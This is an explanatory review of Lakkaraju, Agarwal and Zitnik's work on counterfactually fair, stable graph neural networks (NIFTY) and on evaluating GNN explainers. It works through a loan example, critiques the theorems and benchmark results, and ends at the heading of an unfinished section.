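# Himabindu Lakkaraju's work on fair and stable graph neural networks and on the reliability of their explanations

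## What do fairness, stability and a faithful explanation mean for a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about a graph, a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The nodes may be people in a social network, atoms in a molecule or customers of a bank. A GNN scores each item using its neighbours' features as well as its own, which often makes the GNN more accurate than an ordinary classifier that uses only the item's own features.

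Between 2021 and 2023 Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, published three papers on graph neural networks with Chirag Agarwal, Marinka Zitnik and, on the third, Owen Queen. The papers deal with two concerns. A network that helps to decide on loans or bail may treat people differently because of their gender or race, or change its answer after a trivial change in the data. And the software meant to explain a network's answer may point to the wrong reasons. The terms the papers use for these concerns have exact meanings, some narrower than the everyday ones.

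### Message passing among five loan applicants

Suppose five people apply for a loan. Each applicant has two features, a gender and a yearly income (in tens of thousands of dollars). The bank puts an edge between two applicants when their credit accounts look alike. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) connected clients in the same way in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, where they built a graph of 1,000 clients of a German bank.

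| Applicant | Gender | Income | Neighbours | Neighbours' average income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | 4 | Beth, Carla, David | 5 | 6.5 |
| Beth | woman | 6 | Ana, Carla | 3 | 7.5 |
| Carla | woman | 2 | Ana, Beth | 5 | 4.5 |
| David | man | 7 | Ana, Erik | 4 | 9 |
| Erik | man | 4 | David | 7 | 7.5 |

A GNN computes in layers, and the step that each layer repeats goes by the name of message passing. Every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, pools the messages and combines the result with what it already had. Agarwal and colleagues write one layer as

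h_u(new) = σ( W_a · h_u + W_n · Σ h_v ),

where h_u is the list of numbers that currently represents node u, the sum runs over u's neighbours v, W_a and W_n are weights that the network learns in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The list that comes out of the last layer is the node's embedding, and a classifier turns it into a decision.

One such layer computes Ana's score. The weight on her own income is 1 and the weight on her neighbours' incomes is ½. The layer averages the neighbours' incomes instead of summing them, as many GNNs do, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Ana therefore gets 4 + ½ × (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 6.5. The bank approves scores of 7 and above, so it refuses her. A second layer would also include Erik's income, because he is David's neighbour. Real networks have more features and far more weights, but the arithmetic is similar.

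### Fairness to one person and fairness between groups

Gender plays no part in that score. Suppose that training on past decisions had produced a rule that gives men one extra point. Ana still gets 6.5 and a refusal, but if we change only her recorded gender to "man", she gets 7.5 and a loan. The rule therefore violates counterfactual fairness as Agarwal and colleagues define it, which requires a node's embedding to stay the same when only its sensitive attribute (gender, race, age) flips. In their experiments, they measure the share of people whose decision changes under the flip. Here that share is 20%, because the other four applicants are too far from the cut-off for one point to change their decisions.

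Group fairness compares rates across groups and ignores what would happen to any one person. Write ŷ = 1 for an approval, y = 1 for an applicant who would in fact repay, and s for gender. The two usual measures are the statistical parity gap,

Δ_SP = | P(ŷ=1 | s=0) − P(ŷ=1 | s=1) |,

and the equal opportunity gap, which looks only at people who deserve the good outcome,

Δ_EO = | P(ŷ=1 | y=1, s=0) − P(ŷ=1 | y=1, s=1) |.

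The bank approves one of the three women and both men, so Δ_SP is |1/3 − 1|, or about 0.67. If everyone except Carla would repay, the bank approves one of the two creditworthy women and both creditworthy men, so Δ_EO is |1/2 − 1|, or 0.5.

| Scoring rule | Approved | Δ_SP | Δ_EO | Decisions that a flip changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender ignored | Beth, David, Erik | 0.67 | 0.5 | none |
| One extra point for men | Beth, David, Erik | 0.67 | 0.5 | Ana's |
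| Three extra points for women | all five | 0 | 0 | Ana's and Carla's |

The rule that ignores gender passes the flip test for everybody but leaves a large gap between the groups. The rule that favours women closes both gaps, but Ana and Carla would lose their loans if the bank recorded them as men. So a training method that improves one kind of fairness may not improve the other, and researchers have to measure both.

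The flip test is also weaker than counterfactual fairness, the idea it is named after. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Their definition requires the decision to be the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything caused by group membership had changed too. If women earn less because employers discriminate, Ana would have had a higher income as a man, and perhaps different neighbours in the graph, but the flip test leaves her income and neighbours unchanged.

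In an insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. If an insurer sets prices by colour alone, flipping a customer's race doesn't change the price, but the insurer still overcharges that group, which is unfair by the causal definition. In a simple linear version of the example, an insurer who uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and recover aggressiveness. Pricing on aggressiveness is fair by the causal definition, but the price now changes when race alone is flipped. A price can therefore meet either definition while failing the other, so a guarantee that flipping race changes nothing doesn't establish causal fairness.

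Researchers have also disputed whether the causal notion adds anything to group fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that it is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which means a statistical parity gap of zero. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest causal setting, but gives a counterexample to the converse. In a loan version of his example, a bank scores each applicant by how many standard deviations her income lies above or below the average for her gender. If incomes follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both groups and the gap is zero. But whether a given woman would have kept her rank as a man depends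 on how her two possible incomes are correlated, which no data can reveal because we never observe both for the same person. Silva seems to be right, since the equivalence needs an extra causal assumption.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Ana and Erik have the same income, but the rule that ignores gender refuses her and approves him, only because their neighbours differ. Erik's only edge is to David, who earns the most. Ana has edges to both David and Carla, who earns the least. Deleting the gender column would not help, because the rule never used it.

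This becomes a disadvantage for a whole group when people are mostly linked to others like themselves, a pattern known as homophily. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, counted such links in two samples from the Slovak social network Pokec, with the user's region as the sensitive attribute. In the first sample, 842,961 of 882,765 links, or 95%, joined users from the same region. Given the sizes of the two groups, random linking would give about 54%. The pattern was weaker among some 400 NBA players on Twitter, where 73% of links joined two American or two overseas players, against roughly 61% by chance.

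Dai and Wang then trained a plain neural network on the features alone and compared it with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN. On the first Pokec sample, the GCN was more accurate, at 70.2% against 65.3%, but its statistical parity gap was 9.9 percentage points against 3.8, and its equal opportunity gap was 9.1 against 2.2. The result was less clear on the basketball data, where the equal opportunity gap nearly tripled but the parity gap rose only from 6.0 to 7.9, which is within the variation between runs.

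Larger gaps may arise because a better predictor picks up real differences in outcome between the groups, so they do not prove that the links leak the attribute. Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, tested for the leak directly. They trained a plain network and a GCN on Pokec data without the sensitive attribute, froze the first layer of each, and trained a simple classifier to guess the attribute from that layer's output. With the plain network, the classifier could do no better than assign everyone to the majority group. With the GCN, it recognised minority members far more often when their neighbours were also in the minority.

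Averaging causes this. A GCN of the type that Lin and colleagues analyse replaces each node's numbers with the mean over the node and its neighbours. If most neighbours come from one group, the mean moves towards that group's typical values and reduces the individual differences that might have hidden the group. Their proof covers a simplified network on a random graph, so the experiment is the stronger evidence for real social networks. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how further layers compound the effect. Removing the edges responsible also removes information that the network needs for its task, as *FairProp* (2026) points out.

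### Stable predictions, faithful explanations

A prediction is stable when a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Agarwal and colleagues require that

‖ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)‖ ≤ L · ‖b̃_u − b_u‖,

where ENC(u) is the embedding of node u, b_u lists the node's features and edges, the tilde marks the slightly altered version, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change. If Ana's income rises by 0.1, her score rises by 0.1, so for that feature the factor is 1. Edges are touchier. Without the edge to Carla, the average income of Ana's neighbours goes from 5 to 6.5 and her score to 7.25, and the bank approves her. A flip of gender is itself a change of the input, of size 1 if the bank codes gender as 0 or 1. That is the connection between fairness and stability on which the first paper builds. A small L does not settle the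 decision, though: for someone close enough to the cut-off, even a tiny shift is enough.

Lakkaraju says in an interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, that a loan officer who has to answer for a decision needs to know which factors went into the prediction to decide whether to overrule it. An explainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and identifies what influenced that prediction. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) represent the explainer's output as a mask, with a 1 for each feature or edge that influenced the prediction and a 0 for each that did not. For Ana's refusal, a mask might have a 1 for her income and for the edge to Carla, and a 0 for everything else.

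Such a mask is faithful if the marked parts are enough to reproduce the network's output. To check, one erases the rest and runs the network again. With only her income and the edge to Carla, Ana gets 4 + ½ × 2 = 5, which is 1.5 points below her real score but still a refusal. A mask that keeps the edge to David instead gives 7.5, which is only 1 point above her real score but turns the refusal into an approval. Which mask is more faithful depends on whether one compares scores or decisions. Agarwal and colleagues compare the predicted probabilities for the node and slightly altered copies of it, and call the average difference unfaithfulness.

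An explanation is faithful if it matches how the network makes its predictions, not how the world works. If a network uses gender, a faithful explanation has to mark gender, even if using it is wrong.

An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is stable. Suppose Carla's income rises from 2 to 2.1, and Ana's score barely changes, so she is still refused. The explanation is unstable if the explainer now marks the edge to Beth instead of the edge to Carla. Stability is of little use by itself, because an explainer that marked income for every applicant would be perfectly stable but could be wrong every time.

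### Three papers and the questions between them

Lakkaraju had earlier studied untrustworthy explanations of other kinds of model. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a model that uses one of two perfectly correlated features and an explanation that names the other. The explanation matches every prediction until the features stop being perfectly correlated. In a May 2021 talk, *Towards Robust and Reliable Model Explanations*, Lakkaraju called two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, "brittle" and "unstable".

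The first of the three GNN papers appeared at a conference in 2021 and presented NIFTY, a way of training a GNN to be both counterfactually fair and stable. Agarwal and colleagues proposed other prediction tasks as future work but did not mention explanations. A bank that wants to find out whether its network relies on gender would probably use an explainer, but nobody had analysed theoretically how reliable explainers for GNNs were. *Probing GNN Explainers*, published in 2022, addressed that question. It reused the loan and bail graphs from the first paper and examined whether an explanation is faithful, whether it is stable, and whether it preserves the network's fairness or unfairness.

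Agarwal and colleagues chose measures that work without a known right answer, so that they could use ordinary datasets. A good score on these measures therefore could not show that an explainer had found the right parts of the graph. Showing that requires data with ground-truth explanations, where the parts that determine the correct label are known from chemistry or by construction. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) provides such data and a generator of artificial graphs called ShapeGGen.

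Agarwal is the first author of all three papers. Lakkaraju and Zitnik share equal credit on the first two, and Agarwal and Queen share equal credit on the third. According to the third paper's contribution statement, Zitnik conceived the study; Agarwal and Queen prepared the datasets, built the generator and ran the analyses; and all four, including Lakkaraju, contributed analytic tools and wrote the text.

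## Does NIFTY make a graph neural network both fair and stable?

Flipping a sensitive attribute is a small change to the input, so Agarwal and colleagues train a GNN to ignore flips and other small changes together. Their method, NIFTY (short for "unifying fairness and stability"), works with most existing GNN designs and changes both the loss that training minimises and the weights inside each layer.

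### Training on altered copies of the graph

In every round of training, NIFTY makes two altered copies of the graph. In the noisy copy, each feature except the sensitive one has a 10% chance of receiving a random number drawn from a bell curve, and each edge has a 0.1% chance of being removed. In the counterfactual copy, only the sensitive attribute changes, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Agarwal and colleagues define this flip for one node at a time, with everything else fixed. But *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) and *FairGNN-Bagging* (Valdivia, Barros and colleagues) both describe NIFTY as flipping all the nodes together, a difference that matters for the theory.

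The same encoder, the part of the network that computes embeddings, then processes the original graph and the copies. A similarity loss penalises any difference between a node's embeddings:

L_s = average over nodes u of ½ [ D(t(z_u), sg(z̃_u)) + D(t(z̃_u), sg(z_u)) ].

Here z_u is the node's embedding in the original graph and z̃_u is its embedding in an altered copy. D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction, and t is a small extra layer that predicts one embedding from the other. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the embedding inside it as a fixed target and adjusts only the other one. The technique comes from earlier work on Siamese networks (two copies of one network with shared weights), where it helps prevent a useless solution in which every input gets the same embedding.

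The full objective is

(1 − λ) L_c + λ L_s,

where L_c is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. With λ = 0 the network trains in the ordinary way, and with λ = 1 it would ignore the correct answers altogether. Agarwal and colleagues set λ to 0.6.

NIFTY changes the layers by rescaling W_a, the matrix that multiplies a node's own numbers in message passing. It divides W_a by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the rescaled matrix cannot make any vector longer. It does not change W_n, the matrix that multiplies the neighbours' numbers.

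### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 is about stability. It says that if node u's features or edges change, its embedding moves by at most

‖ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)‖ ≤ ∏ₖ ‖W_a,k‖ · ‖b̃_u − b_u‖,

where the product runs over the layers k and b_u lists the node's features and edges. Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to fairness. A flip from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, so the last factor drops out and the embedding moves by at most ∏ₖ ‖W_a,k‖. After normalisation this product equals 1.

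To prove Theorem 1, Agarwal and colleagues compare one layer's output before and after the change. The difference has two parts, one from the node's own numbers and one from its neighbours':

W_a (h̃_u − h_u) + W_n (Σ h_v over the new neighbours − Σ h_v over the old neighbours).

They drop the second part because training rarely removes an edge. But the theorem is supposed to hold whenever an edge is removed, and then the second part can be large. In the example of the five loan applicants, income is the only feature, with a weight of 1 on an applicant's own income and ½ on the sum of the neighbours' incomes. If Ana loses her edge to David, who earns 7, her score falls by 3.5. Theorem 1 allows a change of at most 1, so it fails for changes to edges.

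Theorem 2's bound does hold if only Ana's gender flips and the network has one layer, because her neighbours' inputs stay the same and the neighbour part is exactly zero. The encoders in the experiments have one layer. With two layers the bound can fail, because the change travels to the neighbours and back. Suppose gender is the only feature, coded 0 for women and 1 for men, and the weights are the same as before. When Ana's 0 becomes a 1, the first layer raises her value by 1 and those of Beth, Carla and David by ½ each. The second layer adds half of their combined increase to hers, so her value rises by 1.75 in total. If all five applicants flip together, as they apparently do in NIFTY's training, Ana's value moves by 1.5 with just one layer.

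Even where the bound holds, it is 1 rather than 0, and in the loan example one extra point for men was enough to change Ana's result from refusal to approval. NIFTY also doesn't normalise the classifier that follows the encoder, so a small change in the embedding can cause a large change in the score.

A further proposition is that any classifier using counterfactually fair embeddings is also counterfactually fair. This is true for the flip test, since the same embedding always leads to the same decision. The proof, however, assumes that fair embeddings contain no information about the sensitive attribute, which counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee. A network that uses only income passes the flip test, but its embeddings still contain some information about gender if men earn more. The theory thus gives little assurance about group fairness and not much about individual decisions, so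 the case for NIFTY has to rest on its experiments.

### Gains in fairness, and their price in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues made three graphs from tables of records. They drew an edge between each pair of records whose similarity reached a set share of the maximum.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Similarity needed for an edge | Prediction | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 bank clients | 22,242 | 80% of maximum | good or bad credit risk | gender |
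| Recidivism | 18,876 defendants released on bail in US state courts, 1990–2009 | 321,308 | 60% | likely to commit a crime if released | race |
| Credit defaulter | 30,000 card holders | 1,436,858 | 70% | will default on a payment | age (25 or under, over 25) |

On each graph, the researchers trained five GNN designs (GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN, Jumping Knowledge and Infomax) with and without NIFTY, five times each. The unfairness score is the percentage of predicted test-set labels that change when the sensitive attribute is flipped, and the instability score is the percentage that change when random noise is added to the features. Neither score measures the effect of changing edges.

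On average, NIFTY lowered unfairness by 92.01% and instability by 60.87%, and both fell in all fifteen combinations of graph and network. The table shows five of these combinations, with all values as percentages and the unmodified network's value first. AUROC, the measure of accuracy, is the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

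| Graph and network | AUROC | Unfairness | Instability | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, GCN | 74.00 → 70.32 | 21.36 → 1.12 | 11.84 → 4.48 | 41.94 → 15.08 |
| Recidivism, GCN | 86.52 → 81.40 | 9.02 → 0.84 | 21.97 → 13.28 | 8.49 → 3.16 |
| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 91.29 → 92.43 | 6.39 → 0.46 | 41.24 → 25.66 | 1.82 → 6.43 |
| Recidivism, Infomax | 89.24 → 79.67 | 6.34 → 0.56 | 14.69 → 13.03 | 7.41 → 4.04 |
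| Credit defaulter, GCN | 72.97 → 71.92 | 2.04 → 0.63 | 5.63 → 0.95 | 10.76 → 12.40 |

The improvement on the flip test is large and consistent. The stability results are weaker, at least on the recidivism graph, where noise still changes 12% to 26% of predictions after training with NIFTY.

NIFTY also tended to narrow the gaps between groups, although its loss doesn't include them. The parity gap fell by 43.56% on average and the equal opportunity gap by 34.70%. But both gaps more than doubled with GraphSAGE on the recidivism graph, and both grew slightly with a GCN on the credit defaulter graph.

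AUROC fell in twelve of the fifteen combinations, so the results don't support Agarwal and colleagues' claim, repeated by Valdivia and colleagues, that NIFTY achieves all this "without sacrificing predictive performance". Some of the losses, such as the GCN's on German credit, are within the variation between runs. But on the recidivism graph, three of the five networks lost between 5 and 10 points, far more than the variation.

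The claim looks better when judged by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the network finds). On German credit, NIFTY left F1 about the same or higher for four of the five networks. But a high F1 on this dataset is no evidence of a useful classifier, because 70% of the clients are good risks. A network that called everyone a good risk would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 82%. It would also have perfect scores for fairness and stability, since its answer would never change. With NIFTY, GIN had an F1 of 82.77% and changed 0.08% of its labels under a flip, which is close to what a constant answer would produce. GIN's AUROC of 69.46 shows that its underlying scores still distinguish between clients, and the GCN's parity gap of 15 rules out a constant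 answer for that network.

An ablation, in which Agarwal and colleagues removed one component at a time, shows where the accuracy goes. They ran it with a GCN on the recidivism graph:

| Version | AUROC | Unfairness | Instability | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 86.52 | 9.02 | 21.97 | 8.49 |
| Normalisation only | 80.02 | 2.61 | 13.69 | 5.86 |
| Similarity loss only | 84.83 | 1.64 | 13.98 | 4.29 |
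| Both | 81.40 | 0.84 | 13.28 | 3.16 |

They conclude that both components are necessary. For stability this seems wrong, as either component alone gives almost all of the gain. For fairness the combination has the best average, but its advantage over the similarity loss alone (0.84 against 1.64) is smaller than the variation between runs. Normalisation alone lowers AUROC by 6.5 points and the similarity loss alone lowers it by 1.7, so a user who cares about accuracy might prefer to leave out the normalisation.

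A smaller λ might help too. With GIN on German credit, λ = 0.1 was enough to cut unfairness by 94.29%, and Agarwal and colleagues report near-perfect fairness and stability with no loss of accuracy for values between 0.1 and 0.5. Their main experiments used 0.6, which is outside that range.

### Do these graphs need a graph network at all?

An edge in the three graphs means only that two records are similar, which is information the records themselves already contain. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the edges add anything. They compared a plain neural network, which ignores the edges, with a GCN, NIFTY and Dai and Wang's FairGNN, which trains a GNN against an adversary that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute. They also ran all four on real social networks: the two Pokec samples and the NBA players. Each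 cell gives the AUROC and then the statistical parity gap.

| Graph | Plain network | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 72.5 / 7.3 | 73.8 / 36.7 | 62.5 / 1.8 | 69.3 / 4.8 |
| Recidivism | 90.7 / 0.8 | 88.8 / 7.4 | 89.1 / 7.3 | 81.3 / 5.0 |
| Credit defaulter | 71.4 / 2.3 | 67.6 / 11.5 | 69.0 / 4.4 | 68.9 / 8.6 |
| Pokec, first sample | 70.8 / 2.8 | 74.9 / 4.8 | 70.7 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 3.5 |
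| Pokec, second sample | 72.1 / 6.6 | 74.9 / 7.8 | 70.4 / 5.8 | 68.8 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 72.5 / 4.0 | 77.0 / 2.0 | 76.3 / 1.9 | 69.3 / 6.2 |

On the recidivism and credit defaulter graphs, the plain network was more accurate than NIFTY and fairer between groups. On German credit, it was about as accurate as the GCN, and its gap between groups was a fifth as large. A bank with such data could skip building a graph and avoid much of the unfairness that NIFTY reduces.

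The recidivism graph is also a poor model of the homophily that makes GNNs unfair on social networks. Ma and colleagues count 162,821 of its 311,870 edges (52%) as joining defendants of the same race. If defendants from two racial groups were linked at random, at least 50% of edges would be expected to do so.

The social networks are a better test of the need for a GNN because their edges do help, and the GCN beats the plain network by 3 to 5 points. But NIFTY's AUROC is no higher than the plain network's on any of the three datasets, and its parity gap is smaller only on the second Pokec sample. Qian and colleagues did not run the flip test, so their results do not count against NIFTY's main achievement.

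Qian and colleagues also found a problem with how Agarwal and colleagues compared NIFTY with FairGNN. A network's fairness varies during training, so the result depends on which point in training is tested. Agarwal and colleagues picked the point with the lowest loss on held-out data for NIFTY and the point with the highest AUROC for FairGNN, whereas FairGNN's own code selects the fairest point among those that are accurate enough. NIFTY's parity gap on German credit was 8.2, 5.6 or 2.6, depending on which of these three rules Qian and colleagues applied. They then used one rule for every method, picking the fairest point at which accuracy was within 5 to 10% of its best. Under this rule, FairGNN's gap on German credit was 1.8, down from 38.1 in the original comparison, but its AUROC was also 13 points lower.

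Researchers have continued to use both the datasets and the method. In *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Nasiri (2025) repeats the criticism that similarity-based edges add no meaningful information, and plans to use Qian and colleagues' data generators instead. Valdivia and colleagues call NIFTY the most widely used framework for counterfactual fairness on graphs. They build on it by training 10 or 20 NIFTY networks on perturbed graphs and combining their predictions by vote.

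*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, June 2026) compared some thirty methods, including NIFTY, on five datasets. On the paper's version of German credit, NIFTY collapsed to a constant prediction. Its accuracy was 71.20%, its F1 83.18%, its AUROC exactly 50 and its parity gap 0, the scores one gets by calling every client in the test set a good risk. FairGNN and FairDrop, which removes edges between similar people, had identical scores. Logistic regression, which uses no graph, also gave every client the same label, but it could still rank them, with an AUROC of 77. The collapse may therefore be due as much to the dataset and the cut-off as to the fairness methods.

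In this German graph, unlike the original, each client has edges to the 10 most similar clients and the sensitive attribute is age. But NIFTY also collapsed on the NBA data, where it predicted a high salary for everyone and was right 38.61% of the time. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders, its predictions varied but were less accurate than a GCN's (51.59% against 65.91%) and less equal between racial groups (a gap of 39.6 against 30.0). It did well only on the Pokec samples, where it was slightly more accurate than the GCN and had similar gaps. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report an average parity gap of 10.09 for NIFTY, but two of the five values averaged are zeros from constant predictions. They attribute some of the baselines' worst results to their own training procedure, which discarded settings with a gap above 20, so the comparison does not show how well NIFTY can perform.

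### The causal objection

Ma and colleagues apply the causal criticism of the flip test to NIFTY. In the recidivism graph, for example, edges depend partly on demographic similarity but stay in place when a defendant's race is flipped. Ma and colleagues also object that the race of an applicant's contacts may affect the bank's prediction about her, which flipping her own race does not reveal. This second objection applies only to graphs.

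Their alternative, GEAR, trains a separate model to generate how the graph around a person would look if sensitive attributes were different. For each node, it selects the 20 most influential nodes in the surrounding graph, counting the node itself. It then changes the sensitive attribute of either the node or its neighbours, generates new features and edges to match, and trains the encoder to give the node the same embedding in every version.

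To test this, they built an artificial graph of 2,000 nodes in which they knew how the sensitive attribute affected features, edges and labels. They put none, half or all of the nodes in one group, regenerated the graph each time, and measured the share of predictions that changed. It was 10.1% with a plain GCN, 20.8% with NIFTY on a GCN, and 0.2% with GEAR. NIFTY clearly didn't deliver fairness in this wider sense, but it may not have made matters worse, because its result varied by 9 points between runs and with GraphSAGE it reduced the share slightly, from 17.2% to 14.7%.

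On the real data, however, NIFTY on a GCN reduced the share of changed predictions from 13.2% to 3.1% on the bail graph and from 4.2% to 0.4% on the credit graph, while GEAR reached 0.3% and 0.1%. Nobody knows the true causal relations in these datasets, so Ma and colleagues had to assume some. They shifted each feature by the average difference between the groups and redrew the edges by similarity. If race affects people's lives in more complicated ways, the true figures could be quite different.

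In practice, NIFTY seems to flip all nodes at once, which partly meets the objection about neighbours because their attributes change too. But a network that relies on gender can still pass. For example, it might favour applicants who have the same gender as most of their neighbours. When everyone's gender flips, each applicant still matches the same neighbours, so the network passes, even though flipping Ana alone could change her result.

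Later work has moved towards explicit causal models. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023) presents CAF, which starts from a causal account of how bias enters the graph and selects counterfactuals to fit it. Such methods depend on their causal assumptions being correct. GEAR, for example, assumes that nothing else in the data influences the sensitive attribute. Simply flipping the sensitive attribute needs no such assumption, so a bank can do it on its own network without knowing why women earn less.

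## How reliable are explainers when nobody knows the right explanation?

A bank that trains its network with NIFTY still needs an explainer to see why the network rejects a particular applicant. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explainers against random masks, using only measures that don't require knowing the right explanation. Random edges reproduced the network's predictions about as well as the best explainers.

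### Three families of explainer

Gradient methods measure how steeply the output rises or falls as an input changes. VanillaGrad computes this slope for each of a node's features and marks the features with the steepest slopes. In the loan example, one more unit of income raises Ana's score by 1. Under the rule that ignores gender, the slope for gender is 0, so VanillaGrad marks income. But slopes depend on units. If the bank recorded income in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars, the slope for income would be 0.0001, and under the rule that gives men an extra point, gender would look 10,000 times as important as income. Integrated Gradients, the other gradient method in the test, cancels the units by averaging the slopes between a blank input and the real one and multiplying that average by the difference between the two inputs.

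Perturbation methods alter the graph and observe what happens to the prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, attach a weight between 0 and 1 to every edge and use gradient descent to find the weights that minimise

−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + α · (sum of the weights) + β · (entropy of the weights).

Here A is the table of edges, X holds the features, σ(M) holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its weight. The first term is small when the network still gives a high probability to its original prediction ŷ. The α term favours small masks, and the β term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer can learn a mask for features in the same way. Ying and colleagues considered plain gradients unsuitable for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and the gradient may be large only in a narrow range between those two states. Two other methods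 in the test, PGExplainer and GraphMASK, belong to the same family. PGExplainer trains a model to score edges, and GraphMASK learns which edges each layer can drop.

Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the network's predictions around one node. GraphLIME takes the node and its neighbours and builds a matrix L of how similar their predictions are, and for each feature k a matrix K_k of how similar the nodes are in that feature. It then looks for the weights β_k that minimise

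½ ‖L − Σ β_k K_k‖² + ρ Σ |β_k|,

where the last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. If applicants with similar incomes get similar scores, income receives a large weight. This is evidence of correlation only. Among Ana and her three neighbours, the one man has the highest score, so gender could receive some weight even under the rule that ignores it. PGMExplainer, the second surrogate method, fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which.

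### Four measures that need no right answer

For each node u, Agarwal and colleagues build a set K containing u and slightly altered copies of it, with noise in the features and a few rewired edges. They write f for the network's predicted probabilities, G_u for the part of the graph around u, E_u for the mask, and t for the operation that erases everything the mask does not mark. D is the distance between two masks. Lower scores count as better on all four measures:

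- Unfaithfulness is the average of ‖f(G_u′) − f(t(E_u, G_u′))‖ over all u′ in K.
- Instability is D(E_u, E_u′), where u′ is an altered copy of u.
- Counterfactual fairness mismatch is D(E_u, E_uˢ), where uˢ is u with its sensitive attribute flipped.
- Group fairness mismatch is | SP(ŷ_K) − SP(ŷ_K after erasing) |, where SP is the statistical parity gap among the predictions for K.

The counterfactual measure does not match its own definition. An explanation is defined as preserving counterfactual fairness if D(E_u, E_uˢ) is proportional to the change in the prediction, so the mask should change when the prediction does. But the score does not include the prediction. Under the rule that gives men an extra point, flipping Ana's gender turns her refusal into an approval, and a good explainer might well return a different mask. The score penalises this, and an explainer that returned the same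 mask for everybody would get a perfect 0.

The group measure's name is misleading because K contains copies of one person, Ana. The measure compares the copies recorded as women with those recorded as men, so it is closer to a flip test than to a comparison of the women and men who apply.

Erasing a feature also means setting it to zero. If the bank codes women as 0, erasing Ana's gender changes nothing. A mask that leaves out gender is therefore exactly as faithful to her own prediction as one that includes it, even when the network favours men. The difference could show up only in the altered copies.

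### What the bounds guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the four measures. Theorem 1 of their paper states that

unfaithfulness ≤ γ · (1 + |K|)/|K| · ‖Δ‖,

where γ multiplies together the largest factors by which the network's layers can magnify a change, and Δ is what the mask removes. For a mask on features, Δ is simply the list of erased feature values. The bound is low if the network is insensitive or if the erased values are small. It applies to any mask, including a random one, so it gives no reason to trust one explainer's choices over another's.

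The proof for feature masks also contains an error. It should use the average length of the erased parts over all the noisy copies, but it uses the length of their average, which can be smaller. Suppose the erased feature is 0 and the noise makes it +1 in one copy and −1 in another. The average length is 1, but the length of the average is 0, so the bound is 0 even if the network's output changes in both copies. A correct bound would need an extra term for the noise. Like the theory behind NIFTY, the proof also ignores changes that travel to the neighbours and back. On the German credit graph, measured unfaithfulness never exceeded the bound, and the methods ranked similarly by bound and by measurement (a rank correlation of 0.72).

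Theorem 8 bounds the group fairness mismatch by an error term comparing predictions before and after erasing, summed over the two values of the sensitive attribute. In the proof, Agarwal and colleagues derive two upper bounds on the parity gap in the true labels, one involving the ordinary predictions and the other involving the predictions after erasing, and then set the two bounds equal. This step is invalid because two upper bounds on the same quantity need not be equal, as with 5 and 7, which are both upper bounds on 3.

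The result can be rescued if the error term means the rate at which the two predictions disagree. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of positive predictions for the two values of the attribute, q₀ and q₁ the same shares after erasing, and d₀ and d₁ the shares of copies whose prediction changes. A share cannot move by more than the fraction of predictions that change, so the triangle inequality gives

| |p₀ − p₁| − |q₀ − q₁| | ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |p₁ − q₁| ≤ d₀ + d₁.

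If the error term means a difference in error rates, the theorem is false. Suppose half the women would repay, and all of them are approved before erasing but refused after it. The error rate for women is 50% both times, so the difference is 0. But if all the men are still approved, the parity gap rises from 0 to 1.

The remaining theorems bound instability and counterfactual mismatch for VanillaGrad, GraphMASK and GraphLIME. These bounds limit how much an explainer's raw scores can change. But a mask keeps only the highest scores, and a tiny change in the scores can alter which ones it keeps.

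### Seven explainers against random masks

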